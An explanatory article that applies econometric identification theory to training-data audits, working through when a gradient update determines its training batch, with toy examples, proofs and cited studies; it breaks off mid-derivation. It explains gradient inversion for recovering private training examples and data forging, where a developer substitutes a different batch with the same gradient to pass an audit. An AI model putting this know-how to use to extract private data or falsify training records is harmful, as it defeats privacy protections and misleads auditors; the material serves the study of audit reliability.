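# Can a Model Update Reveal Which Data Produced It? The Identification Problem in Training-Data Audits

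## What does it mean for an update to identify its training data?

In a training-data audit, an outside party tries to establish which data went into a machine-learning model. Copyright holders, regulators and people whose personal records may be in a dataset all have reasons to want an audit, and privacy law gives some of them legal grounds for one. In the simplest version, the auditor has copies of the model from before and after one training step, along with the company's statement of which data it used for that step. The auditor can recompute the step to check whether the stated data would turn the earlier copy into the later one.

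Even if training on the data the company named would turn the one copy of the model into the other, it does not follow that the company used those data. Some other collection of data might have produced the same change, and then a false statement would pass the auditor's check too. Economists have studied problems of this kind, which they call identification problems, for about a century, and their vocabulary fits the auditor's situation closely.

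### One training step

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. It takes an input x, such as a photograph stored as a list of pixel values, and returns an output, such as a probability for each of ten categories. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the parameters. LeNet, a small network for reading handwritten digits, has 61,706 parameters in the version used for the experiments in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024).

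Training requires examples, each of them an input x paired with a label y that gives the right answer. For sorting images into classes the usual format is a one-hot label, a list with a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 everywhere else. The loss ℓ is a number that measures how badly the model's output fits the label on one example. At each step the training software picks b examples, called the batch B, and averages their losses:

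L(B; θ) = (1/b) Σ ℓ(f(x; θ), y), summed over the examples (x, y) in B.

Then it computes the gradient, ∇L(B; θ). This is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the average loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. To lower the loss, the software moves every parameter a little way against its entry:

θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ − η ∇L(Bᵢ; θᵢ).

Here i counts the steps and η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that the developer chooses. The procedure is stochastic gradient descent ("stochastic" because the software usually picks the batches at random), and the change from θᵢ to θᵢ₊₁ is the update. An auditor who knows η and has both checkpoints gets the gradient back by subtracting and dividing, so in this plain version of the method the update and the gradient carry the same information. (Many developers use variants that blend in earlier gradients. There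 the auditor also needs the running totals that the software keeps between steps.)

A training record is the full sequence of saved checkpoints together with the batches claimed to connect them. To replay a step, the auditor loads θᵢ, computes the step from the stated batch, and compares the result with the recorded θᵢ₊₁. Suliman and colleagues have the auditor accept the step if the distance between the two is below a small threshold, because the same calculation rarely gives identical results on different hardware. We can ignore this noise at first and assume exact arithmetic, because a batch that can't be identified from exact numbers is no easier to identify from rounded ones.

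### Supply, demand and a prankster

The standard example of an identification problem comes from markets. A demand curve gives the quantity buyers want at each price, and it slopes down. A supply curve gives the quantity sellers offer at each price, and it slopes up. Each year the market settles where the two cross, and a statistician sees only the price and quantity at that point. Both curves also shift from year to year for reasons nobody has recorded. After thirty years the statistician has thirty points and wants to know the slopes of the two curves.

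Identification is easy to get wrong. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of the subject, traces the discovery of the identification problem to Philip Wright. In 1915, he pointed out that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which oddly sloped upward, was really a supply curve. Shifts in demand had traced out the supply curve.

Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, made the difficulty vivid with a prankster who knows the true curves and wants to pass off false ones. Let true demand be q = 10 − p + u and true supply be q = 2 + p + v, where q is quantity, p is price, and u and v are the unrecorded yearly shifts. The prankster adds two-thirds of the demand equation to one-third of the supply equation, which gives

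q = 22/3 − p/3 + (2u + v)/3,

and announces that this is the demand curve. (The weights are Koopmans's; the other numbers are just convenient.) It slopes down, as a demand curve should. In a year without shifts the market settles at a price of 4 and a quantity of 6, which fits the false curve as well as the true one. If a bad harvest takes 2 off supply, the market settles at 5 and 5, and that fits too. It has to: any price and quantity that satisfy both true equations satisfy every weighted sum of them. A different mixture, two-fifths of demand and three-fifths of supply, makes a false supply curve that slopes up and fits equally well.

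Anyone who accepted the false curves would believe that buyers respond to price a third as strongly as they do, which is a serious mistake when predicting the effect of a tax. Another thirty years of prices and quantities would not help, because the false curves would fit those years too.

Knowing that a variable affects only one of the two curves can identify the other. Suppose rainfall affects the harvest, and so supply, but has no effect on what buyers want at a given price. Mixing any of the supply equation into the demand equation would bring in rainfall, which doesn't belong there, so only the true demand curve remains possible. The supply curve is still unidentified until someone adds a variable that shifts demand alone, such as consumers' income. Koopmans also noted that an assumption about the unrecorded shifts, u and v, can rule out mixtures. If u and v are independent of each other,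 the shifts in the mixed equations generally are not, which distinguishes them from the true equations.

### What economists mean by "identified"

Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, turned this into definitions that are still in use. A structure is one complete account of how the data arise, with a value for every parameter. A model, unlike in machine learning, is the set of structures the investigator is willing to consider. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they generate the same probability distribution for the variables the investigator observes. A structure is identified if the model contains no other structure equivalent to it, and a single parameter is identified if it has the same value in all the equivalent structures.

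Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in the dictionary entry *identification*, give nearly the simplest possible example of failed identification. An observable quantity has a mean equal to μ₁ − μ₂, and the investigator wants to know μ₁ and μ₂ separately. If the difference is 3, the two values could be 7 and 4, or 103 and 100. The difference is identified, but μ₁ and μ₂ are not unless the investigator knows something else about them, such as that one is three times the other.

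Lewbel counts more than two dozen terms for kinds of identification in the literature and argues that they all concern whether the observable population determines what one wants to know. A parameter is point identified when exactly one value is compatible with the observations. It is set identified when the observations rule out some values but leave several, which form the identified set. In Lewbel's illustration, household budget data include the share spent on food but not the share spent on clothing. If food takes 30 per cent on average, clothing takes between 0 and 70 per cent, so the data narrow the average clothing share without determining it.

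Some features of a structure can be identified even when the whole structure cannot. In one of Koopmans's variants, demand depends on this year's income and last year's income, and supply depends on neither. The price slope of demand is then unidentified. But mixing the supply equation into the demand equation shrinks both income effects by the same factor, so their ratio is the same in every mixture and can be identified.

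Sometimes the differences between equivalent values don't matter. Multiplying a demand equation by 2 changes every coefficient but not the curve, so economists set the coefficient on quantity to 1 by convention, which is called a normalisation. Lewbel warns that whether a normalisation is harmless depends on what the investigator wants to know. A study of how many dollars people would pay for a product needs to estimate the scale of the index, so it can't set that scale by convention.

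There are two standard tests for identification, both easiest to see with simultaneous equations. The order condition is a matter of counting: to solve for a number of unknowns, one generally needs at least as many equations. The rank condition is that enough of those equations be independent. The pair x + y = 5 and 2x + 2y = 10 passes the count and still has endlessly many solutions, because the second equation repeats the first. In Koopmans's linear systems with G equations, the order condition requires the model to exclude at least G − 1 variables from the equation of interest, which for one market with two curves means one variable. The rank condition adds that the excluded variables must really be at work in the other equations. If rainfall turns out to have no effect on the harvest, leaving it out of the demand equation achieves nothing, and the prankster is back in business. (For nonlinear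 systems a similar test on the matrix of derivatives can establish uniqueness among nearby values only.)

Identification comes before estimation, which means obtaining accurate values from limited data. Koopmans separated the two by supposing that the investigator knows the exact distribution of the observable variables, as if from infinitely many observations, and then working out what would remain unknown. Schrimpf (2025) makes the same distinction in *Identification*, a set of lecture notes for economics students, explaining that identification concerns what could be learned from infinite data and must come before estimation. If two values are observationally equivalent, an investigator cannot tell which is correct by using a bigger sample, a better algorithm or a larger computer.

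Koopmans and Reiersol wrote that the restrictions in a model should come from prior knowledge of the subject, and possibly from considerations of simplicity, but never from the wish to identify the quantity of interest. This rules out assuming whatever would make the identification problem go away, which is an obvious temptation here.

### From curves to batches

In a training step, the unknown is the batch and the observation is the gradient. The auditor knows the parameters, the network's architecture, the loss and the learning rate. The gradient identifies the batch if no other admissible batch gives the same gradient. This holds for every admissible batch if and only if the map from admissible batches to gradients is one-to-one.

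An econometrician infers parameters from data, whereas the auditor has all the parameters and tries to infer the data. A second difference is that a training step involves no probability distribution, since the checkpoint and the batch fully determine the gradient. So one might reasonably doubt whether identification, which is defined through distributions, applies here.

*A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) concludes that identification does not need a statistical model. Its definition starts from a set of all the possible situations. One function maps each situation to what the investigator observes, and another maps it to what the investigator wants to know. The wanted quantity is identifiable at a particular observation if every situation that would produce that observation gives the same value for the quantity. It is identifiable everywhere if this holds for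 every possible observation. In one of the paper's examples, some answers from a fixed group of people are missing. The available replies determine the answer of each person who replied but not the average over the whole group, and neither claim requires probability.

For the audit, the situations are the admissible batches of b examples, the observation is the gradient g at the known checkpoint, and the wanted quantity is the batch itself. The identified set (Basse and Bojinov say "identification region") is then

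{ B : B is admissible and ∇L(B; θᵢ) = g }.

The definition of "admissible" plays the same role here as the economist's model of a market. For images, a natural choice is the valid domain, meaning the inputs and labels that real data can take. Suliman and colleagues restrict inputs to whole pixel values from 0 to 255 and labels to one-hot vectors. The old warning about convenient assumptions still applies, because the company's software may blur or otherwise alter the pictures before training, and the inputs used to compute the gradient may then not be whole pixel values. An auditor who assumes whole values because they yield a unique batch has assumed the conclusion.

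One kind of ambiguity is always present and never matters. The gradient is an average, and an average does not depend on the order of its terms, so shuffling the examples within a batch changes nothing. Nobody auditing a company cares which photograph came third. Treating the batch as an unordered collection is therefore a harmless normalisation. Suliman and colleagues accordingly count two batches as distinct only when one contains an example that the other lacks. (Strictly, that definition ignores repeats. A batch with example A twice and B once does not count as distinct from one with A once and B twice, though their gradients will usually differ.)

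Without the learning rate η, the auditor can work out the gradient's direction from the two checkpoints but not its size. The size helps to rule out batches, so the auditor can't safely set η to 1 by convention.

A model with a single parameter w provides a small example. Its output for input x is wx, and its loss is ½(wx − y)², where y is the label. The derivative of the loss with respect to w is x(wx − y), which equals −xy when w = 0. The admissible inputs are 1, 2 and 3 and the admissible labels are 0 and 1, so there are six possible examples. Each batch holds two examples, repeats allowed, which gives 21 possible batches. Starting from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, these batches produce only seven different gradients. The table shows examples as (input, label).

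| Gradient | New value of w | Batches that produce it | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | any two examples with label 0 | 6 |
| −0.5 | 0.05 | (1, 1) with any example labelled 0 | 3 |
| −1 | 0.10 | (2, 1) with any example labelled 0; (1, 1) twice | 4 |
| −1.5 | 0.15 | (3, 1) with any example labelled 0; (1, 1) with (2, 1) | 4 |
| −2 | 0.20 | (1, 1) with (3, 1); (2, 1) twice | 2 |
| −2.5 | 0.25 | (2, 1) with (3, 1) | 1 |
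| −3 | 0.30 | (3, 1) twice | 1 |

An auditor who knows the learning rate can identify the batch if w moves from 0 to 0.25. If w moves to 0.20 instead, two batches remain possible, and more computation cannot rule out either. The batch is therefore identifiable at some observations but not others, which is why Basse and Bojinov distinguish identifiability "at an observation" from identifiability "everywhere". If the auditor sees w move to 0.20 but doesn't know the learning rate, the gradient could be any negative number in the table, and 15 of the 21 batches remain possible.

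The table also shows that counting equations can mislead when the unknowns are discrete. The gradient has one entry, so there is one equation for four unknowns (two inputs and two labels). By the order condition, the data should not be identifiable. Yet the answer is unique at −2.5 and −3, because few combinations of whole numbers add up to the right total, and only one does at those extremes.

Comparing the number of unknowns with the number of equations is much more informative when the unknowns can take any real value. The digit images used with LeNet are 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers each, so a batch of 100 has 78,400 unknown pixel values, while the gradient gives 61,706 equations. If pixels could be arbitrary real numbers, that shortfall alone would rule out a one-to-one map. A batch of 50 has only 39,200 unknowns, fewer than the number of equations, so whether the map is one-to-one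 would depend on whether the equations are independent. But actual pixel values are whole numbers, as in the miniature, so having more unknowns than equations does not by itself prove that a second valid batch exists.

The counterpart of estimation here is the search for a batch that produces the observed gradient. Methods that try to reconstruct training examples this way are called gradient inversion. A failed search proves little, because the batch may be unique but hard to find. Finding a batch that matches the gradient doesn't prove that it is the original one either. In the 0.20 case, a program could return a batch containing (2, 1) twice, match the gradient perfectly, and be wrong about the data. A new kind of record could distinguish the two candidates if it bears differently on each, as rainfall does for supply and demand.

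### Recovering a batch, checking a batch, ruling out an example

People who talk about auditing training data tend to run together several jobs that need different things from the gradient.

An auditor who has the update but no statement from the company has to recover the batch from scratch. This is the most demanding task, since it requires both that the identified set contain a single batch and that there be a practical way to find it. Someone trying to steal private data from a gradient faces the same task.

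Checking a batch that the company has stated is far easier. The auditor replays the step, and if the result differs from the recorded checkpoint by more than rounding can explain, the statement is false, whether or not the update identifies the batch. A match shows that the stated batch belongs to the identified set, but if the set has other members, it doesn't show that the company used that batch. Suliman and colleagues describe a stronger reading, which goes with a scheme called proof of learning. If training started from random parameters and every step of the record passes replay, the record counts as proof that the company trained on the listed data and on nothing else. Ruling out other data in this way requires assuming that the updates identify the batches.

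The miniature shows how that assumption can fail. Suppose the company trained on (1, 1) and (3, 1) without the right to use (3, 1), but tells the auditor that the batch was (2, 1) twice. The auditor replays the step, gets exactly w = 0.20, and has no grounds to object. This is data forging, which means presenting different data as the source of an update because they yield the same or nearly the same gradient. Suliman and colleagues treat forging and gradient inversion as related problems with opposite starting points. An inverter has a gradient and looks for the batch that produced it, while a forger has the true batch and looks for a different one with the same gradient.

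An auditor who only has to check a claimed batch may not need the update to identify it, because a company can lie only with a substitute batch that it can find. If equivalent batches exist but finding one is computationally infeasible, a match at replay is still good evidence in practice. The auditor is then relying on a claim about computational difficulty, which needs its own support. This argument doesn't help an auditor who has to recover the batch, because the existence of a second candidate leaves it uncertain which one the company used, even if no one could find that candidate.

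The remaining task is to show that a particular example was absent from the training data. A company may need to do this when it denies an allegation that it trained on someone's photograph, perhaps one based on a membership inference attack (a statistical test for whether a given example was in a model's training data). It may also need to do this when it claims to have "unlearned" an example, meaning that the model is now what it would have been had it never trained on that example. Suliman and colleagues point out that a forged record that passes replay would falsely support either claim, and the model would then appear to have been both trained and not trained on the same photograph.

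Like the ratio of income effects in Koopmans's demand curve, an example's absence from the batch can be identified even when the full batch cannot. This requires every batch in the identified set to lack the example. When w moves to 0.20, the auditor cannot tell which of two batches the company used, but neither contains an example with label 0, so all three of those examples were certainly absent. The three examples with label 1 remain undecided. When w moves to 0.15, all six examples are undecided, since each appears in at least one of the four compatible batches and is missing from at least one other.

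Over a whole training run, the photograph's owner can prove from the updates alone that it was used if there is just one step at which every compatible batch contains it. To prove from the updates that it was never used, the other party must show that no compatible batch at any step contains it.

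## When does the gradient of one example determine that example?

A batch of one example is the simplest case to start with because its gradient involves no averaging, though companies rarely train this way. For one common kind of network, the gradient almost always identifies the example, and anyone who has the gradient can recover the input by division.

### Dividing one gradient by another

A fully connected layer consists of units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant of its own, the bias. For unit j the sum is

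zⱼ = wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + … + bⱼ.

An activation function then turns zⱼ into the unit's output. The usual choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The outputs become the inputs of the next layer. In a network that sorts images, the last layer has one unit per class, and the softmax function converts these units' sums into probabilities.

A unit's weights and bias affect the loss only through zⱼ. Let δⱼ, the error signal, be the rate at which the loss changes as zⱼ rises. Raising the bias by a tiny amount raises zⱼ by the same amount, so the bias gradient is δⱼ. Raising the weight on input xₖ by that amount raises zⱼ by xₖ times as much, so the weight gradient is δⱼxₖ. It follows that

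xₖ = (∂ℓ/∂wⱼₖ) / (∂ℓ/∂bⱼ), provided δⱼ is not zero.

Suppose a network classifies two-pixel images as cats or dogs, and the training example is a cat with pixel values 50 and 200. The network has one hidden unit, with both weights at 0.01 and a bias of −1.5. For this example, the unit computes 0.5 + 2 − 1.5 = 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The cat score is the hidden unit's output minus 1, and the dog score has a weight and bias of 0, so both scores are 0 and softmax gives each class a probability of 0.5.

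The loss is cross-entropy, which for a one-hot label is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Its error signal at the output layer is the predicted probabilities minus the label, here (0.5, 0.5) − (1, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5). The hidden unit feeds the cat score with weight 1 and the dog score with weight 0, so its error signal is −0.5. The gradients for its two weights are −0.5 × 50 = −25 and −0.5 × 200 = −100, and its bias gradient is −0.5. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient recovers the inputs, 50 and 200, and requires no knowledge of the label or the later layers.

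*R-GAP* (Zhu and Blaschko, 2020) credits the formula to a 2018 paper by Phong and colleagues. Both papers concern federated learning, in which people train a shared model by sending in gradients instead of their data. The formula shows that this can provide little privacy.

Every unit with a non-zero error signal yields its own copy of the image, and Zhu and Blaschko suggest averaging the copies when the gradient is noisy. An auditor could also compare the copies to test whether the gradient came from a single example. If two copies differ, it came from more than one, because, as *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) explains, division then returns a mixture of the inputs.

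### The uniqueness proof

Suliman and colleagues prove this for fully connected networks of any depth with biases, softmax outputs and cross-entropy loss. If two examples with one-hot labels produce the same gradient at the same parameters, they are the same example (Proposition 1). The inputs can be any real numbers, so the result doesn't depend on limits on pixel values.

The proof first shows that the inputs are equal. Let (x, y) and (x′, y′) be two examples with the same gradient. Their first-layer bias gradients agree, so δⱼ = δ′ⱼ for every unit j. Their first-layer weight gradients also agree, so δⱼxₖ = δ′ⱼx′ₖ = δⱼx′ₖ. Cancelling a nonzero δⱼ gives xₖ = x′ₖ for every pixel k.

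For the label, the proof turns to the last layer. If ŷ is the list of predicted probabilities and v is the total of the label's entries, the error signal there is vŷ − y. The same argument as before shows that the last layer received the same inputs in both cases, so ŷ is the same too. Equal bias gradients then give vŷ − y = v′ŷ − y′, or

y = y′ + (v − v′)ŷ.

One-hot labels both total 1, so the final term vanishes and y = y′.

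This last step uses only the fact that the two totals are equal. Once the input is known, a label such as (0.7, 0.3) can therefore be identified just as well as a one-hot label, provided the auditor knows that the entries total 1. If the total were free, adding a multiple of ŷ to the label would not change the gradient, because a label equal to the model's own prediction has an error signal of zero. In the cat example, the label (3, 2) totals 5 and gives an error signal of 5 × (0.5, 0.5) − (3, 2) = (−0.5, 0.5), the same as (1, 0).

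At batch size one, the one-hot rule therefore acts as a normalisation, like the economists' convention of setting the coefficient on quantity to 1. The auditor loses nothing by using it, since (3, 2) doesn't assign the image to a class.

### When every unit is off

Cancelling δⱼ is valid only if some unit in the first layer has a non-zero error signal. Suliman and colleagues don't state this condition, and Proposition 1 is false without it. The version of the result in *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) requires at least one non-zero derivative at the output of each fully connected layer involved. *Perfect Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) also requires at least one unit with a non-zero bias gradient.

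Changing only the hidden unit's weights in the cat-and-dog network, both to −0.01, produces a counterexample. The unit's sum is now −0.01x₁ − 0.01x₂ − 1.5, which is negative for every image with pixels between 0 and 255. ReLU therefore outputs 0, and a slight change in the sum doesn't change that output, so the error signal is 0. The cat score is always −1 and the dog score is always 0, so the probability of "cat" is about 0.27 for every image.

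| Parameters | Gradient for any image labelled "cat" | Gradient for any image labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit's weights and bias | 0 | 0 |
| Output weights | 0 | 0 |
| Bias of the cat score | −0.73 | 0.27 |
| Bias of the dog score | 0.73 | −0.27 |

All 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible two-pixel images produce the same gradient when labelled "cat", so restricting the inputs to valid pixel values does not rule out any of them. In a larger network, two images with the same label also produce the same gradient if every first-layer ReLU unit is off for both, because the later layers then receive only zeros.

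The gradient still reveals the label, however. Softmax probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so they never equal a one-hot label, and the error signal at the output layer is never exactly zero. For the same reason, Proposition 1 has no exceptions in a network with biases and no hidden layers, which is multiclass logistic regression.

A hidden unit's error signal can also be zero when the unit is on. If the unit fed the cat and dog scores with a weight of 1 each, the cat score would always be 1 below the dog score, and the unit's error signal for a cat would be −0.73 + 0.73 = 0. Geiping and colleagues observe that if a trained network's loss has a gradient of zero at several different inputs, no one can use the gradients to tell those inputs apart. They add that in practice an image's gradient is rarely entirely zero.

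At the start of training, a layer's units are very unlikely to all be off by accident. If the biases are zero and the random weights are as likely to be positive as negative, each unit has an even chance of being off for a given image. In a modest layer of 100 units, the chance that all of them are off is about 1 in 10³⁰. This estimate doesn't apply to trained networks, and a company that chose its own parameters could switch the units off deliberately.

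The auditor can check whether the gradient determines the example, because the observation includes the first-layer bias gradient. If any entry of that bias gradient is non-zero and the auditor knows that the batch held one example, only one example could have produced the observed gradient. In Basse and Bojinov's terms, the example is identifiable at those observations, though not everywhere.

### Leaving out the biases

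Zhu and Blaschko point out that this division is impossible in networks without biases. The auditor still has the products δⱼxₖ but doesn't have δⱼ on its own.

For logistic regression without biases, which Suliman and colleagues analyse later in their paper, the whole gradient consists of the products xₖ(ŷⱼ − yⱼ). If the image is completely black, every xₖ is 0 and so is the gradient, whatever the label. With ten classes, ten different examples are observationally equivalent. Here the auditor can identify the image, since only a black one gives a gradient of zero, but not the label. (If the software rescales the pixels before training, the exception applies to whichever image comes out as all zeros.)

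Images that aren't black can be ambiguous in a different way, because the products determine the proportions between pixels but not the overall brightness. Zhu and Blaschko show that in two-class networks without biases, a dimmer copy of an image, which they call "twin data", can produce exactly the same gradient.

For example, in logistic regression with labels y = ±1, the gradient is −yx/(1 + e^μ), where μ is the model's score for the image multiplied by the label, so a large μ means a confident correct answer. Halving the brightness halves x, but it also halves μ, which makes the model less confident and the denominator smaller. The two effects balance when 1 + e^μ = 2(1 + e^(μ/2)), at μ = 2 ln(1 + √2) ≈ 1.763. If the image (100, 200) has that μ, then (50, 100) has the same gradient. On a real computer, this particular match could be extremely close but not exact, because scores computed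 exactly from stored weights and whole pixel values are rational and this μ is irrational. A bias in the first layer would reveal δⱼ and so rule out (50, 100).

Leaving out the biases doesn't reliably hide data, though. *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (Chen and Campbell, 2022) shows that an investigator who can work out the error signal from the later layers can divide the weight gradient by that signal instead of by the bias gradient.

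### Convolutional layers

Image networks usually begin with convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters, each a grid of perhaps 3 by 3 weights, across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. Because each weight is used at every position, its gradient is a sum over all positions, and dividing it by the bias gradient gives only a weighted average of many pixels. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) concluded that the method for fully connected layers could not extend to convolutional layers, because convolutional layers have far fewer weights than inputs.

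Later work found additional equations that constrain the input. Suppose an image is a row of three pixels, and a filter with two weights covers first the left pair and then the right pair. The two resulting sums pass through a ReLU to a fully connected layer with biases. Dividing that layer's weight gradients by its bias gradients recovers the two sums, and working backwards gives their error signals. The three unknown pixels must then satisfy four equations, two from the filter's outputs and two from its gradients.

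That is enough by the order condition, but some of the equations may be redundant. If both filter weights are 1, the outputs give a sum of 30 for the left pair of pixels and 50 for the right pair. If the two error signals are also equal, the gradients give the same two sums. The image (0, 30, 20) then has exactly the same gradient as (10, 20, 30), as do 29 other images with valid pixel values. With filter weights of 1 and 2, the left output would instead be 10 + 2 × 20 = 50. Subtracting the left pair's sum of 30 gives 20 for the middle pixel, and the two sums then give the other pixels.

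Zhu and Blaschko solve systems like this layer by layer, from the output back to the image. Their method requires the rank of each layer's equations to equal the number of inputs to that layer. Chen and Campbell calculated the ranks for eight small convolutional networks that take colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each. One of the networks has six 4-by-4 filters that move two pixels at a time. Its first layer has 1,350 equations from outputs and 288 from gradients. The reported rank is 1,470 short of the required 3,072, so only 1,602 of these 1,638 equations are independent.

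If the first layer gives too few independent equations to determine every pixel value, other real-valued images produce the same gradient. Here, the image can be changed in 1,470 independent ways without affecting the filter outputs or the filter gradients. Everything after the first layer also stays the same, so adding more layers can't rule out the altered images. These may or may not include an image with whole-number pixel values.

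Zhu and Blaschko's method reproduced the images with a mean squared error (the average squared difference per pixel value) of 0.0000 in the two of the eight networks where no layer had a shortage. In the other six, the error was between 0.035 and 0.055. Each figure is an average over only two images. In some of the six, only a later layer had a shortage, which is weaker evidence that the gradient does not determine the image. The inputs to a later layer must be ones that some image could produce, and that restriction may be enough to determine them even where this method fails.

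When ReLU outputs 0, the input could have been any negative sum, so the output supplies no equation for the pixels. The most recent work, *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues, 2025), avoids this problem by relying on the gradient equations. These need only the slope of the activation function, and ReLU's output determines its slope, which is 0 if the output is 0 and 1 otherwise.

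They can then solve for each colour channel separately if the layer has enough filters. A 32-by-32 channel has 1,024 unknowns and each 5-by-5 filter supplies 25 equations, so gradients alone would require at least 41 filters. On the single images they display, their mean squared error was about 3 × 10⁻⁹, compared with 0.0056 for Zhu and Blaschko's method.

The method starts by dividing gradients at a fully connected layer, so it too requires a non-zero error signal there. It also works less well with activation functions such as GELU and SiLU, whose slope can't be determined from the output alone. Its version for larger images requires a fully invertible activation function, which excludes ReLU.

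Some convolutional networks leave an ambiguity that no method can remove. Geiping and colleagues tested a network that treats the image as if its opposite edges were joined. If such a network's filters move one pixel at a time and it averages over all positions before the final layer, then shifting the whole picture sideways, with the pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the other, does not change the gradient. Their reconstruction therefore could not locate the object in the picture. This ambiguity would hardly matter to a photographer who wants to know whether a company used a particular photograph, because every candidate is a shifted copy of the same photograph. It would matter more in the three-pixel example, where the 31 candidates are different pictures.

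## When do different batches give the same gradient?

In a batch of several examples, each entry of the gradient is an average over the examples' individual gradients. A single average doesn't determine the numbers that went into it, but the gradient contains one average for every parameter, and together these sometimes determine every example.

For unit j in the first layer and pixel k, the entries are

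weight gradient = (1/b) Σ δⱼ(m) xₖ(m)

bias gradient = (1/b) Σ δⱼ(m),

where m runs over the b examples and δⱼ(m) is unit j's error signal for example m. Dividing one by the other now gives only a weighted average of that pixel across the batch, with weights the auditor doesn't know.

### Counting equations

A network with no hidden layers, d pixels and n classes has dn weights and n biases, so its gradient gives dn + n equations. Each example has d unknown pixel values and n unknown label entries. Eloul, Silavong and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Privacy against Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning by using Mixing*, point out that a bigger batch adds unknowns without adding equations. For 784-pixel digits in ten classes, there are 7,850 equations and 794 unknowns per example. The order condition therefore holds for batches of up to nine examples (7,146 unknowns) and fails at ten (7,940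 unknowns).

Nine examples are already too many, because some of the equations follow from others. Suliman and colleagues prove that an example's error signals at the output layer sum to zero across the classes. The gradients for the tenth class are therefore minus the sum of the gradients for the other nine, so at most 7,065 of the 7,850 equations are independent.

Deeper networks have more parameters and so more equations. For the gradient to determine the batch in a network with a single numerical output, b(d + 1) must not exceed the number of parameters (Wang, Lee and Lei, 2023, *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably*). Even a large network can have too few equations for a large batch. The largest image network that Suliman and colleagues tested has 5,742,986 parameters and takes 3,072 numbers per picture, so the pixel values outnumber the equations once a batch reaches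 1,870 pictures, and some of their batches held 2,000.

Different batches can produce the same gradient when the gradient has fewer components than the batch has unknown values. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, w and c, its output for input x is wx + c, and its loss is ½(wx + c − y)². If w = 1, c = 0 and every label y is 0, the gradient for c is the average of the inputs, and the gradient for w is the average of their squares. The batches (0, 4, 5) and (1, 2, 6) both have average 3 and average square 41/3, so they produce the same gradient. If inputs can be any real numbers, the three-input batches that produce this gradient form a circle.

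Even here, the gradient is enough to identify some batches. If the inputs average 3 and their squares average 9, every input must equal 3, so no other batch gives the same gradient as (3, 3, 3).

### A test for nearby batches

Passing the count isn't enough, so the auditor also has to check a rank condition. For real-valued inputs with known labels, the condition applies to the Jacobian, a matrix with a row for every gradient entry and a column for every pixel value in the batch. Each number in the matrix is the rate at which its row's gradient entry changes with its column's pixel value.

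If the columns are linearly independent (full column rank), every small change to the inputs changes the gradient. The true batch then has a neighbourhood that contains no other batch with the same gradient, and economists would call it locally identified. In the two-parameter model, a batch with inputs 2 and 4 has this Jacobian:

| | Input 2 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for c | ½ | ½ |
| Gradient for w | 2 | 4 |

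Neither column is a multiple of the other, so the batch is locally identified. A batch of three would have three columns of two numbers each, which cannot be linearly independent.

*Local Identification of Nonparametric and Semiparametric Models* (Chen, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2014) describes a full-rank derivative matrix as a classical sufficient condition for local identification. The best-known version is in Rothenberg's *Identification in Parametric Models* (1971), which proves that under weak regularity conditions a parameter is locally identifiable exactly when its information matrix is nonsingular. This matrix measures how strongly the distribution of the data responds to small changes in the parameters.

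A training step has no such distribution, but we can create one by imagining independent normal noise with variance σ² in each gradient entry. The information matrix for the inputs is then JᵀJ/σ², where J is the Jacobian. This matrix is nonsingular exactly when J has full column rank, so the Jacobian test is the counterpart of Rothenberg's theorem.

A batch can fail the test and still be identified. For a batch with inputs 3 and 3, the two columns of the Jacobian are equal, yet no other pair has an average of 3 and an average square of 9. Rothenberg's regularity conditions exclude this case because the rank is 1 at this batch but 2 at nearby batches with unequal inputs. Dufour and Hsiao note that higher-order derivatives can provide local identification when the first-order test fails, but that estimates from limited data then behave much as if the parameters were not identified. Here, changing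 the inputs to 2.99 and 3.01 changes the average square by only 0.0001.

A batch can pass the full-rank test and still share its gradient with a distant batch. Reordering the examples always produces such a batch, but this is harmless. The "twin data" of Zhu and Blaschko are a more serious case. The image (100, 200) and its dimmer twin (50, 100) give the same gradient, and the Jacobian has full rank at both.

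Even when the Jacobian has full rank, reconstruction can be unreliable if the Jacobian is nearly singular. In *Understanding Deep Gradient Leakage via Inversion Influence Functions*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) show that small disturbances to the gradient then cause large reconstruction errors, and they say such Jacobians are common in deep networks. Their analysis assumes that only one input matches any given gradient, so it shows how sensitive the reconstruction is to noise but can't establish that the gradient identifies the input.

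### Changing a batch without changing its gradient

The single hidden unit in the earlier cat-and-dog network has both weights at 0.01 and a bias of −1.5. Suppose the batch is two cats, (50, 200) and (100, 150). Each picture's pixels total 250, so the hidden unit outputs 1 and has an error signal of −0.5 for both.

Suppose we add 10 to the first pixel of the first cat picture and subtract 10 from its second pixel, then do the reverse to the second cat picture. The pictures become (60, 190) and (90, 160). Each still totals 250, so the hidden unit and everything after it behave as before. The gradient for the hidden unit's weights is −0.5 times the average picture, which is still (75, 175), so the whole gradient is unchanged.

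If the second picture were a dog, its error signal would be +0.5. The changes would then cancel only if both pictures changed in the same direction.

Proposition 2 of Suliman and colleagues generalises this to fully connected networks of any depth. Let W be the table of first-layer weights, with one row per pixel and one column for each of the d₁ units. Let D be the table of first-layer error signals, with one row per example and one column per unit. A table P lists the changes to the inputs, with one row per pixel and one column per example. The gradient stays exactly the same if

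WᵀP = 0 and PD = 0.

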